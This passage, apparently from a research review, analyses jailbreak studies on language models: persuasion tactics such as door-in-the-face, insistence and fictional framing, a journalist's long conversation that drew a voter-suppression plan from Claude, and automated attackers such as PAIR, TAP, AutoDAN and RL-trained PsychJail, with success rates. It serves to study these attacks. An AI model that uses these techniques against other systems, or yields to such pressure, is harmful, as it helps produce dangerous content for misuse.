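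Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro comply about equally often when asked directly, but the retreat has opposite effects on them. On 29 of the 60 questions, it raised compliance on Opus 5 and lowered it on Gemini, and it did the reverse on none. The odds ratio is about 4.6 on Opus 5, close to the 5 in Cialdini's original experiment and far above the human average, and about 0.05 on Gemini. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest models from OpenAI and Google complied less often after the retreat, as did Haiku 4.5, the only Anthropic model to do so.

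### What the controls add

All nine models, including the three from the Wharton experiment, complied less after a harmless opening question, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. One guess is that a factual exchange leads the model to stick to facts and avoid opinions. The drop did not appear when Jordan tried the same approach with requests from benchmarks.

This finding matters when choosing a baseline. A careful experimenter might well have compared the retreat with the harmless opening, because both involve two turns. Door-in-the-face would then seem to work on all nine models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro gaining a point instead of losing 23. The harmless opening was supposed to be neutral but had a large effect of its own, as did the control prompts in the Wharton experiment.

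The unrelated request separates two possible effects. One comes from having just turned down anything at all, the other from retreating to a smaller version of the same request. With $P$ for the compliance rate,

$$P_{\text{retreat}} - P_{\text{direct}} = \underbrace{(P_{\text{unrelated}} - P_{\text{direct}})}_{\text{earlier refusal}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{retreat}} - P_{\text{unrelated}})}_{\text{related concession}}$$

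In the second set of conversations, the total on Opus 5 was 38.3 points, of which 16.8 came from the earlier refusal and 21.5 from the concession. On Haiku 4.5, the earlier refusal lowered the total by 30.5 points and the concession raised it by about 12. The concession's effect was positive on all nine models and statistically significant on seven. The models differ mainly in how they respond to having just refused something.

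Opus 5 refused the larger request outright in only 57.5% of these conversations. In many of the others, it supplied part, and sometimes all, of the ranking. It then answered the small question at least 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after an outright refusal. These figures imply that more than 60% of the compliant answers behind its 65.8% rate came from conversations without the refusal that defines door-in-the-face. Those conversations look more like foot-in-the-door, since the model had already gone along with some of what the user wanted.

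A gain remains even without these conversations. The 42.3% rate isn't fairly comparable with the overall direct rate of 29.3%, because questions that draw outright refusals are harder to begin with. Jordan therefore compared each question with its own direct rate and found that compliance after an outright refusal was 27 to 34 points higher, depending on the weighting.

Jordan suggests that a model keeps to the position it took in its last reply, so its reason for refusing matters. When Opus 5 refused the small question directly, it usually objected that any answer would be a guess. Two AI raters, working independently, both gave this label to 53 of the 60 refusals, and they did not agree on any as a moral objection. A model that has declined to present a ranking as fact can still offer a personal pick without contradicting itself, whereas writing even a shorter set of harmful instructions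 would contradict an earlier refusal to write them.

This explanation is based only on behaviour, and it doesn't show why the Opus models react so differently from Gemini. A rival explanation is that some models recognise the tactic and resist it. No model mentioned a persuasion tactic in any of the 5,400 replies after the larger requests, though a model could recognise one without mentioning it.

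### Requests from benchmarks

The gain disappeared when Jordan switched to requests from public benchmarks that models refuse. Jordan tested six models, giving each one requests it had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Such requests were scarce because most refusals didn't change when Jordan asked again. The test used 399 pairs of model and request, with one conversation per condition for each pair.

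No model gained significantly from the retreat. Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points, but it had only 30 requests, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7. That rules out a gain close to its earlier 36.5 points but doesn't prove that the technique backfired. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the clearest loss, 16 points in the conversations where it had refused the larger request.

The two sets of questions differ in what the user would get from an answer. The 60 original questions ask only for an opinion. About 92% of the benchmark refusals that the classifiers agreed on were of requests for something usable, such as a procedure or a script. To test whether this matters, Jordan had a model rewrite 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The target complied every time with 263 of the rewritten requests. If the rewriting had changed nothing,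 chance would have produced about 29 such cases.

The result required no persuasion, and it supports the earlier worry about softened requests in the paraphrasing studies. But Jordan didn't test rewrites that kept the content just as usable, so some of the effect could come from the new wording.

These results don't show how a retreat affects requests for dangerous instructions. The main questions concern opinions about institutions, and all are in English and follow one template. Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. The benchmark test left out the clearly harmful prompts. For someone who wants usable content, the evidence so far favours escalation over retreat. On the version of GPT-5 mini that both experiments used, commitment raised compliance by 33 points in the Wharton experiment, while the retreat raised it by a non-significant 5 points in Jordan's,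 though the two teams made very different requests.

### Insistence

A user can also keep asking for the same thing. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model press another for five turns to write a persuasive essay against established fact. The six topics were creationism, a flat Earth, climate denial, the supposed dangers of vaccines, racial differences in intelligence and Holocaust denial.

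The attacker model received the claim to defend and an instruction to bring a new argument each turn. If the target kept refusing, the attacker was instructed to ask for the same essay in the voice of a fictional character. It generated everything else, including the argument that other AI systems accept such requests and that refusing is a form of censorship. Three models each played both roles, with ten conversations for each pairing and topic, 540 in all. The table gives the share of conversations that produced an essay.

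| Attacker | Against Grok 4.20 | Against Qwen3.5-397B | Against Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

The topic mattered at least as much as the pairing of attacker and target. Targets wrote an essay in 53 of 90 conversations about creationism, 10 about vaccines and one about Holocaust denial. Some counts were low because Qwen, as attacker, refused to make some of the requests. It never made the opening request for Holocaust denial and made fewer than half of those about race, so many of those conversations never tested the target.

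Nogueira and colleagues' data don't fully support their description of these as essays that the target would refuse to write if asked directly. The targets produced an essay in the first turn, before any pressure, in 6% of all conversations and in 24% of those about creationism. Opus 4.7 did so in 17% of its conversations. The study didn't separately test what happens when a user simply asks once, or asks five times, from scratch each time.

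That second comparison would help, because five turns also give the user five chances to succeed. At 24% per try, five fresh requests for a creationist essay could succeed at least once up to 75% of the time, more than the 59% that the conversations achieved. Repetition could therefore explain the whole result for that topic, but not for the other five, where the first-turn rate was roughly 2 to 3%. Five tries at that rate would succeed at most about 14% of the time, and the conversations reached 23%.

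The later turns therefore did help, but perhaps not through insistence. Across all conversations, the share that had produced an essay rose from 6% after the first turn to 22% after the second and 26% after the third, then barely changed. The attackers introduced new arguments and switched to fiction in those early turns, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. Grok rarely used the fictional frame and was the least successful attacker, which hints that the frame accounted for much of the attackers' success, though Grok may also just argue less well.

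The judge's rule also favoured the attacker. A conversation counted as a success if an essay appeared in any turn, even if the target later withdrew it or attributed it to a character. In at least five conversations about climate change, Opus 4.7 wrote the full essay but refused to remove a note calling it one-sided, explaining that the user could delete the note. Someone who wants text to distribute can still use the essay in these cases, so counting them is reasonable, but a stricter rule would produce lower rates.

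The target model's generation affected the attack success rate more than the attacker's strength did. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, complied at least 78% of the time with each of five attackers, including another copy of itself. Within the newer Qwen3.5 family, a target about a hundred times smaller than the largest model complied at most 9 percentage points more often than the largest did.

### A journalist's long conversation

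The longest conversation in this literature is a test that the news site Transformer ran on Claude Opus 4.6 before the US midterm elections, described in the news report *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The conversation began with an alternative history of Iceland and moved to modern American elections over several days and nearly 50,000 words. Claude wrote increasingly detailed fiction about foreign interference and revised its ideas when challenged. It eventually produced an 11-page plan for a social media campaign to discourage people from voting.

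The path resembles Crescendo, in that the model built on its own earlier text, but fiction and persona drift may also have contributed. Transformer learned of the method from an anonymous source and got a similar result on a second account, so the outcome was not a one-off. The article doesn't report how many attempts failed or compare the method with a direct request. Anthropic had reported that two other models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, responded appropriately in 90% and 94% of its own multi-turn simulations of influence operations. As Stokel-Walker acknowledges, those figures can't replace the missing data because they describe different models. The Transformer test shows that Opus 4.6 could produce such a plan, but not how often a user who tried would succeed.

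## Attacks found by search at run time

The Transformer test took several days of steering by hand, but software can do the same kind of trial and error in seconds. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. Against the open model Vicuna, PAIR found a working prompt in 34 seconds on average, at a cost of about three US cents.

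PAIR and its successors run a separate search for each request, trying prompts on the target model and using its replies to choose what to try next. No model's weights change during the search. Information about the target is kept only in the program's running record, which most programs discard before the next request.

### The search problem

For a harmful request $q$, the program looks for the prompt $x^*$ whose reply gets the highest score from the judge:

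$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X(q)} J(q, M(x)), \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ queries}$$

$M(x)$ is the target's reply to the prompt $x$, $J$ is the judge's score, and $X(q)$ is the set of prompts the program can reach from the request $q$. $B$ is the query budget, the number of times the program may query the target. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula, in which the judge is a small model that rates how harmful each reply is.

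No program can find the highest-scoring prompt, because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length and the only way to learn how the target will reply to a prompt is to send it. Most programs therefore stop at the first reply that passes. Unlike blind repetition, they also steer towards whatever the judge scores highly, including replies it scores highly by mistake.

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, breaks such programs, which it calls searchers, into three components. The state space is what the program searches, either whole prompts or only a suffix attached to the request. The goal can be direct, such as a reply that a judge calls harmful, or a proxy that is easier to measure, such as a reply that opens with agreement. The operation is how the program gets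 from one candidate to the next. GCG, for example, searches suffixes, aims for a reply that opens with agreement, and uses gradients to swap tokens.

### PAIR

PAIR searches over whole prompts, has a direct goal and uses a language model to write them. This attacker model receives the harmful request and instructions to write a prompt that will get the target to fulfil it. The target replies, and the judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the judge's score to the attacker model's conversation. The attacker model then writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt.

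The target receives each prompt in a fresh conversation, so an earlier refusal can't make another more likely, as it often does in a continuous chat. The attacker model can still use that refusal when it writes the next prompt.

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 requests, with up to 90 queries each and the open model Mixtral as the attacker. They report the average number of queries for the requests that succeeded. The last column below counts the queries for all requests, including 90 for each failure, and divides the total by the number of successes.

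| Target model | Success rate | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | none | none |

Three of the 100 requests happened to succeed early against Claude 1, which is the only reason the reported figure makes it look quicker to jailbreak than Gemini Pro. PAIR still needs far fewer queries than GCG, which used about 256,000 per request and succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna and 2% against Llama 2.

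The "iterative refinement" in PAIR's full name may matter less than the name implies. Chao and colleagues write that the method depends critically on the exchange between the two models, yet they found most jailbreaks in the first or second round, and the first round uses no feedback. Very long runs did worse because the attacker model began to repeat itself. They therefore used many short runs in parallel, which is closer to trying many openings than to improving one. Removing the written assessment lowered success on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, but the same pair of models had scored 88% in the main test, so the drop is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

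The choice of attacker model made a larger difference. Against Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its own safety training and because it had trouble producing the required format.

The researchers compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%) but counted 16% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier that made this mistake on only 7% of the failed attempts but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. That trade-off is sensible for a search, because the program continues after a missed jailbreak and may find another that the judge recognises, whereas a false positive ends the search and counts as a success. Llama Guard counted none of Claude 2's 9,000 replies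 as jailbreaks, so it evidently doesn't mistake plain refusals for help.

### Trees, populations and templates

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, a program that has the same goal as PAIR but works differently. The attacker model writes several versions of each prompt, so the search branches like a tree. An evaluator model discards unpromising versions before they reach the target. After the target replies, only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

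On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Branching accounts for most of the gain. Removing it cut success on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing only pruning kept the success rate within 12% of TAP's but nearly doubled the number of queries. These counts include only queries to the target, and pruning reduces them partly because it adds work for the evaluator.

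*Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) shares attempts across branches of the search tree, which turns the tree into a graph. The paper reports up to five times the success rate of earlier methods on robust models such as Llama, though the attacker needs somewhat more computation.

Genetic search works quite differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, start with a handwritten jailbreak of the "Do Anything Now" kind and have a language model rewrite it into a varied population of prompts. In each generation, the program keeps the prompts with the best scores and swaps sentences among the rest. It also replaces words with near-synonyms that appear in high-scoring prompts. (At least one other jailbreak method, which optimises suffixes, also goes by the name AutoDAN.)

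The score comes from a proxy goal. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the tokens of an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is", the score of a prompt $x$ is

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(r_j \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1}),$$

the log-probability that the target's reply begins that way. AutoDAN needs the target's own probabilities to calculate this. Against a closed model that doesn't reveal them, an attacker has to reuse prompts that worked on an open one.

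GPTFuzzer, also from 2023, uses a language model to alter templates, which are jailbreak prompts with a gap for any request. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that it has to start with prompts that already work. Programs of this type often add successful templates to their library, so a template found with one request can help with the next.

The models in these early tests are now several generations old. Wu and colleagues reran several of the methods on somewhat newer open models, using 520 requests and one classifier as the final judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR succeeded 53% of the time, GCG 30% and AutoDAN 0.6% (three requests). Wu and colleagues explain that this model often opened with agreement and then gave an evasive answer, and that such responses count as progress under AutoDAN's score. On Qwen2.5 7B, AutoDAN reached 52%, slightly more than PAIR's 48%, so the usefulness of AutoDAN's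 score as a proxy depends heavily on the target model.

Their own program, ECHO, scores the whole reply and builds new prompts only through small word changes. It reached 66% on Llama 3.1 8B when they counted a single output per request, and 80% when they counted the best of 25 outputs saved during the search. It can make more than 900 queries per request, ten times PAIR's original budget.

None of these reruns included a leading commercial model. The best evidence on such models comes from Chen and colleagues, whose search over social cues still usually succeeded across a group of newer models that included GPT-5.1. Success rates from different papers are a poor guide to progress, since published figures for PAIR on Llama 2 range from 4% to 68%.

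### Reasoning models as attackers

All these programs need someone to design the search. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested whether a sufficiently capable model could attack without a human-designed search. They used large reasoning models as attackers and hid their written reasoning from the target.

Four of these models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) each received a harmful goal and a set of instructions, then talked to each of nine target models for ten turns. No program controlled when they revised, branched or gave up on an approach. Unlike in PAIR, the target kept the whole conversation, so the attacker model could build up to a request gradually. With 70 goals, this made 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5.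 Only a 5, which meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 goals drew a 5 from at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target. If every pair had the same independent chance $p$ of succeeding on a goal, that result would require only

$$1-(1-p)^{36} = 0.971 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 9.4\%.$$

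The real chances varied far too much for 9.4% to serve as an estimate, but the headline figure clearly doesn't describe what one attacker model can do to one target. The rates for individual targets are more informative, although each still combines the efforts of all four attackers. The study reports these for seven of the nine:

| Target model | Goals that drew a top score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
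| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring help with two goals, while DeepSeek-V3 did so with 63. Claude refused in about half of its replies, compared with 4% for DeepSeek-V3.

The attackers differed almost as much. Across all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often described its tactics in the messages it sent, or stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini usually stopped once they had an answer, while Grok kept asking for more detail.

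When the researchers sent the 70 requests to the targets directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than three. Each direct request was a single message, while the search could draw up to 40 replies, but extra tries alone probably don't explain the gap. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so repeating a request should have produced nearly the same reply.

In a second control, DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, acted as the attacker with the same instructions. Only 4 of 900 replies earned a top score. One weak attacker can't establish Hagendorff and colleagues' conclusion that advanced reasoning is essential. Reasoning alone also isn't enough to make a model an effective attacker, since the replies to Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, had a lower average harm score (0.55) than the replies to DeepSeek-V3 (0.89).

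The word "autonomous" also needs qualification. The attacker model did not appear to succeed when its instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The full instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing, explained how to handle refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. Much of the human design had moved from the search program into these instructions. The claim that jailbreaking is now "accessible to non-experts" therefore applies mainly to non-experts who have good instructions, and the researchers withheld theirs.

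They also warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models erode the safeguards of others. Their experiment shows that some current models can do this, but it doesn't compare successive generations of attackers. In a small test of a defence, the researchers attached a fixed safety instruction to every message sent to the targets, and DeepSeek-R1 got a top score in only 5 of 900 replies. They didn't measure how much this reduced the models' usefulness, and the attacker couldn't adapt its instructions to the defence.

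### Why the prompts look like social pretexts

The prompts these searches find tend to use stories, roles and legitimate-sounding reasons for the request. PAIR's attacker worked from three sets of instructions, one each for role-play, logical appeal and authority endorsement. The role-play instructions produced 82 of its 88 jailbreaks of Vicuna, and the authority instructions were typically the least effective. Hagendorff and colleagues found flattery or rapport-building in 85% of their attackers' messages, an educational or research pretext in 69% and a hypothetical situation in 66%.

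One explanation is that the attacker, like the target, inherited conversational habits from human text. The attacker learned from many examples of people persuading others, and the target learned how people usually respond. Lin and colleagues add that training data full of human characters lets a model play a very wide range of roles, which safety measures cover less well.

Chao and colleagues found some indirect support when they tested whether prompts transfer between models. PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4 27% of the time and on Gemini Pro 25%, compared with 4% on each for GCG's strings. They think readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because their training data is similar. But GCG did slightly better than PAIR on GPT-3.5 (57% against 52%), and hardly any PAIR prompts worked on Llama 2 or the Claude models, which presumably learned from similar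 text too. Later training seems able to block most of these prompts, even if models share weaknesses from pre-training.

It's harder to show that a search finds social pretexts on its own, because in most of these studies the researchers supplied them. PAIR's instructions named its three approaches and gave examples. Without the examples, success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%, and the prompts became more direct and less creative. AutoDAN started with a role-play prompt, and GPTFuzzer started with jailbreaks that people had written. In the reasoning-model study, the attackers' strategies mostly matched those in their instructions and showed "little additional creativity". The 82 of 88 result is therefore decent evidence that role-play worked better on Vicuna than two other social approaches, but not that an attacker would have chosen role-play without such instructions.

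ECHO works without a social pretext. It has no attacker model or template, and its operations can't build a character or a story, yet it beat every method Wu and colleagues compared it with on all five of their targets. Some of its edits remove alarming words, so part of its success may come from making requests milder. A search can only find prompts that its operations can produce, so when the operation is a language model instructed to be persuasive, the prompts will be persuasive prose.

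The other common explanation is that readable prompts get past filters that catch odd strings. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model and blocks anything above a threshold. Chao and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among the plain requests, then sent both attacks' prompts through it:

| Target model | PAIR | PAIR with filter | GCG | GCG with filter |
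|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 81% | 56% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 17% | 57% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 40% | 4% | 0% |

The filter nearly eliminates GCG's successes and barely affects PAIR's on two of the three models. On GPT-3.5, PAIR loses two thirds of its successes, so such a filter can also stop readable prompts. The paper doesn't explain this drop.

A perplexity filter can't explain why PAIR's attacker produced role-play, because the filter was applied only after the search had finished. Filters do give researchers a reason to build attacks that write readable text, and AutoDAN's designers say that was their aim. Filters also help determine which attacks still work on a protected system. But a perplexity filter should be no more likely to pass a role-play prompt than an equally fluent direct request.

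## Attacker models trained to write the prompts

A learned attacker is a language model that researchers have trained, over many requests and replies, until the prompts it writes tend to succeed. Most search programs discard information about a target after each request, but a learned attacker retains it in its weights and may need only one or two tries on a request it has never seen.

### One problem instead of many

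Search looks for a prompt, while training looks for weights. Let $\pi_\theta$ be an attacker model with weights $\theta$ that reads a request $q$ and writes a prompt $x$. As before, $M(x)$ is the target's reply and $J$ is the judge's score. Training looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\; x\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[J(q, M(x))\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

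The first term is the average score over a collection of requests, $D$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the attacker could learn to write gibberish that the judge happens to score highly.

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach amortized optimization because it spreads the computation of one long training run over all later requests.

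Many of these attackers are trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge's score is the reward. Training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that earn high rewards. Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuned paraphraser was simpler because it only imitated prompts that had already worked.

### Four ways to find offensive replies

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes an early comparison of these methods. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. The target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and any question counted as a successful attack if a classifier rated the chatbot's reply as offensive. This wasn't yet jailbreaking in the strict sense, because the researchers weren't trying to get answers to particular requests that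 the chatbot refused.

They first prompted a language model, without any extra training, to list questions one might ask someone. Of 500,000 questions, 3.7% (more than 18,000) drew an offensive reply. Showing the model some of the successful questions as examples raised the rate, and fine-tuning it on them worked about as well but produced less varied questions. Reinforcement learning, which started from the fine-tuned model, was the most effective. With the lightest penalty, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply.

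However, 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask what someone would do if they were invisible, which often worked. With a heavier penalty, its questions were about as difficult and as varied as those written by paid human testers.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

The objective itself explains much of this. If $S(x)$ is the average score of prompt $x$ on a given request, the attacker that maximises the objective writes each prompt with probability

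$$\pi^*(x\mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid q)\; e^{S(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two prompts were equally likely before training, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. With $\beta = 0.02$, the better prompt becomes $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely as the other, so the weaker one nearly disappears. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better prompt becomes only 1.2 times as likely, so both remain in use. But the attacker learns rather little at that setting, because a prompt that always works becomes only about seven times as likely as one that never does.

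Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point to a second cause in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. The objective doesn't reward the attacker for trying anything new, so training reinforces the first few prompts that work. They added a novelty reward, which is higher when a prompt shares few phrases with the attacker's earlier prompts and differs from them in meaning, and which falls each time the attacker repeats an idea. They also added a bonus for randomness in the attacker's output.

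In a test on text continuation, the new attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were far more varied. Against models that follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies and wrote more varied prompts. Rewarding variety in the target's replies, an earlier idea, didn't help much because prompts that draw varied replies can still resemble each other.

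The problem, often called mode collapse, persists. *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes most red-teaming methods as producing prompts with similar meanings.

### Attackers trained on harmful requests

AdvPrompter, the system that Paulus and colleagues built, writes a readable ending for a given harmful request. Its training alternates between two steps. A search program builds a good ending word by word, choosing among words the attacker suggests, and the attacker then trains to reproduce the result. (The team also tried ordinary reinforcement learning, with poor results.)

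On requests it hadn't trained on, AdvPrompter succeeded against Vicuna 7B 33% of the time with one try and 88% with ten. Against Llama 2 7B, its success rates were 1% and 8%, or 13% and 46% when its training started from endings that the search had built against Vicuna 13B. These rates come from keyword matching, which counted at least one harmless answer as a success because the added ending had changed the meaning of the request. Under a stricter judge, the ten-try rate on Vicuna 7B was 73%.

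If the target refuses nearly everything at first, nearly every reward is zero and the attacker has little to learn from. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) therefore weakened the target's safety training to three different degrees and had the attacker practise on the weakest version first. Before that, the attacker had imitated 2,000 examples and trained on a reward for prompts that were varied and still asked for the original content. The second requirement matters because persuasive rewrites can easily soften a request.

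Their attacker succeeded on an average of 65% of requests across eight models, ranging from 36% on Claude 3.5 to 90% on Vicuna. PAIR averaged 42% in the same tests. A version that skipped the imitation stage averaged 56%, with less variety.

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses weakened models to provide earlier rewards, but its attacker explores general strategies and drops redundant ones early. The paper reports success rates up to 16.63% higher than existing methods. The 2025 preprint describes tests on 18 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

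### Training over whole conversations

*PsychJail*, released in August 2026 by Zeyu Feng and three colleagues at China's Academy of Military Sciences, combines reinforcement learning with the 40 persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues. The attacker, a model with only 3 billion parameters, has up to five turns. In each turn, it writes an analysis of the target's last reply, names a technique and writes a message. The target sees only the message.

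The design draws on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory from consumer research that people respond differently to a tactic once they recognise it. A good persuader should therefore notice when a tactic has stopped working and switch to another.

Training had two stages. The attacker first imitated 5,686 conversations in which a much larger model without safety training had tried to persuade the four target models. Feng and colleagues kept unsuccessful conversations as well as successful ones, because they wanted this stage to teach the format without favouring any technique. Reinforcement learning followed, with several conversations per request. Training made the attacker's choices more likely if a conversation scored above the average for its group. If $s_t$ is the judge's score for the reply in turn $t$, the reward for success is

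$$\max_{t}\; \frac{s_t}{t},$$

so success in the first turn earns five times as much as success in the fifth. The attacker earns this reward only if it wrote an analysis in the required format in every turn.

The four targets were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, all small open models from 2024. The team tested 543 requests on each and compared PsychJail with ten other methods, four of which send a single message. The HarmBench classifier, a model fine-tuned to recognise harmful compliance, judged every reply.

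PsychJail succeeded 87.3% of the time on average, slightly more than the 86.2% for TROJail, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning over whole conversations. The best single-message method reached 63.6%, and Jailbreak-R1 reached 51.5%.

### How much the persuasion techniques add

TROJail is the most useful comparison for PsychJail because it has no list of persuasion techniques. The published averages differ by 1.1 percentage points, but they give the smallest benchmark the same weight as the largest. If every request counts equally, the gap is about 10 successes out of 2,172, and TROJail does slightly better on Llama. A difference that small could easily be chance. Training over whole conversations seems to account for most of PsychJail's success, and the 40 techniques add little that this test can detect.

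Feng and colleagues argue from their ablations, in which they removed one part of the design at a time, that the psychological design matters:

| Version of the attacker | Average success on Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|
| Complete | 93.0% |
| No extra reward for early success | 90.4% |
| Success rewarded even without an analysis in every turn | 87.7% |
| No partial reward for correct format | 84.4% |
| No imitation stage | 66.5% |

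Most of these parts concern training technique. The third row comes closest to testing the psychology, but the reward checks only that an analysis is present and in the right format, so the attacker could earn it with a poor analysis. Removing only the list of techniques would test the main claim, but none of the versions does this.

The timing of the successes also fits the theory poorly. On average, the first message alone succeeded on 66% of requests, slightly more than the best single-message method. The attacker has no reply to analyse at that point, so it can't be adapting to how the target interpreted its tactic. Later turns added about 21 percentage points, some of which may come from adaptation and some from having more chances.

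The same classifier supplied the reward in training and scored the final test. An attacker trained this way can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. People checked whether the messages used the intended techniques, but nobody checked by hand whether the replies were harmful. The comparison also leaves out the plain requests, so it doesn't show how many of them the targets would have answered anyway.

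### Differences between the four models

The attacker used only 27 of the 40 techniques, and a few of them produced nearly all the successes. Storytelling succeeded in 63% of attempts on Qwen, 47% on Gemma and 38% on Llama. Logical appeal succeeded in 53% of attempts on Llama and 47% on Qwen, while appeals to shared values almost never worked on Llama. On Mistral, techniques based on commitment or relationships accounted for 7.8% of successes, compared with at most 2.5% on the other models.

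The names describe the messages fairly well. Two judge models agreed that 86% of a sample of 2,000 messages used the technique the attacker had named.

Feng and colleagues use entropy, $H$, to measure how widely the successes are spread across techniques. A value of $H$ bits is equivalent to $2^H$ techniques used equally often. This equivalent number is lowest for Gemma, at about 2.1, and highest for Mistral, at about 3.4. The attacker had 40 techniques to choose from but ended up relying on two or three, which looks like a milder form of the collapse that Perez and colleagues saw.

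The reward probably contributed to the small role of foot-in-the-door, which needs at least two turns, because success in the second turn earns only half as much as success in the first. Commitment was the strongest cue in the Wharton experiment, so this discount may explain the result here more than any resistance in the targets does.

Feng and colleagues call Llama a "rationalist", Qwen "credibility-driven", Gemma a "narrative monoculture" and Mistral "broadly persuadable", but label these profiles as conjecture. The attacker chose which technique to use and when, so techniques it saved for later turns were tried on requests where an opening message had already failed. They acknowledge that measuring a model's real susceptibility would require assigning techniques at random at the same point in a conversation.

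### Transfer between targets

The average of 87.3% combines four attackers, each tested on the model it had trained against. The team also tested each attacker on the other three models. The rates below count every request equally.

| Attacker trained against | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 80% | 89% | 77% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 | 64% | 93% | 72% | 89% |
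| Gemma 2 | 70% | 92% | 82% | 93% |
| Mistral | 47% | 85% | 45% | 94% |

A single attacker used on all four models would average between 68% and 84%, depending on which model it had trained against.

Feng and colleagues conclude that training against a harder target produces a more general attacker. They compare average success on the three models each attacker wasn't trained on, which is 84.6% for the attacker trained on Gemma and 57.2% for the one trained on Mistral. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first average includes Mistral, an easy target, while the second includes Gemma, a hard one. On Llama and Qwen, which were new to both attackers, the gap is about 15 points instead of 27. Their conclusion still holds, since the attacker trained on Mistral did worst on every other model.

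However, the other models weren't entirely new to the attacker, because the conversations it imitated in the first stage involved all four. A cleaner test would use a model that wasn't involved in training.

### When training pays for itself

Training costs a lot at the start and saves a little on each request afterwards. Take an invented case in which search needs 20 queries per request, a learned attacker needs 2, and training the attacker uses 100,000 queries. For $N$ requests, learning becomes cheaper when

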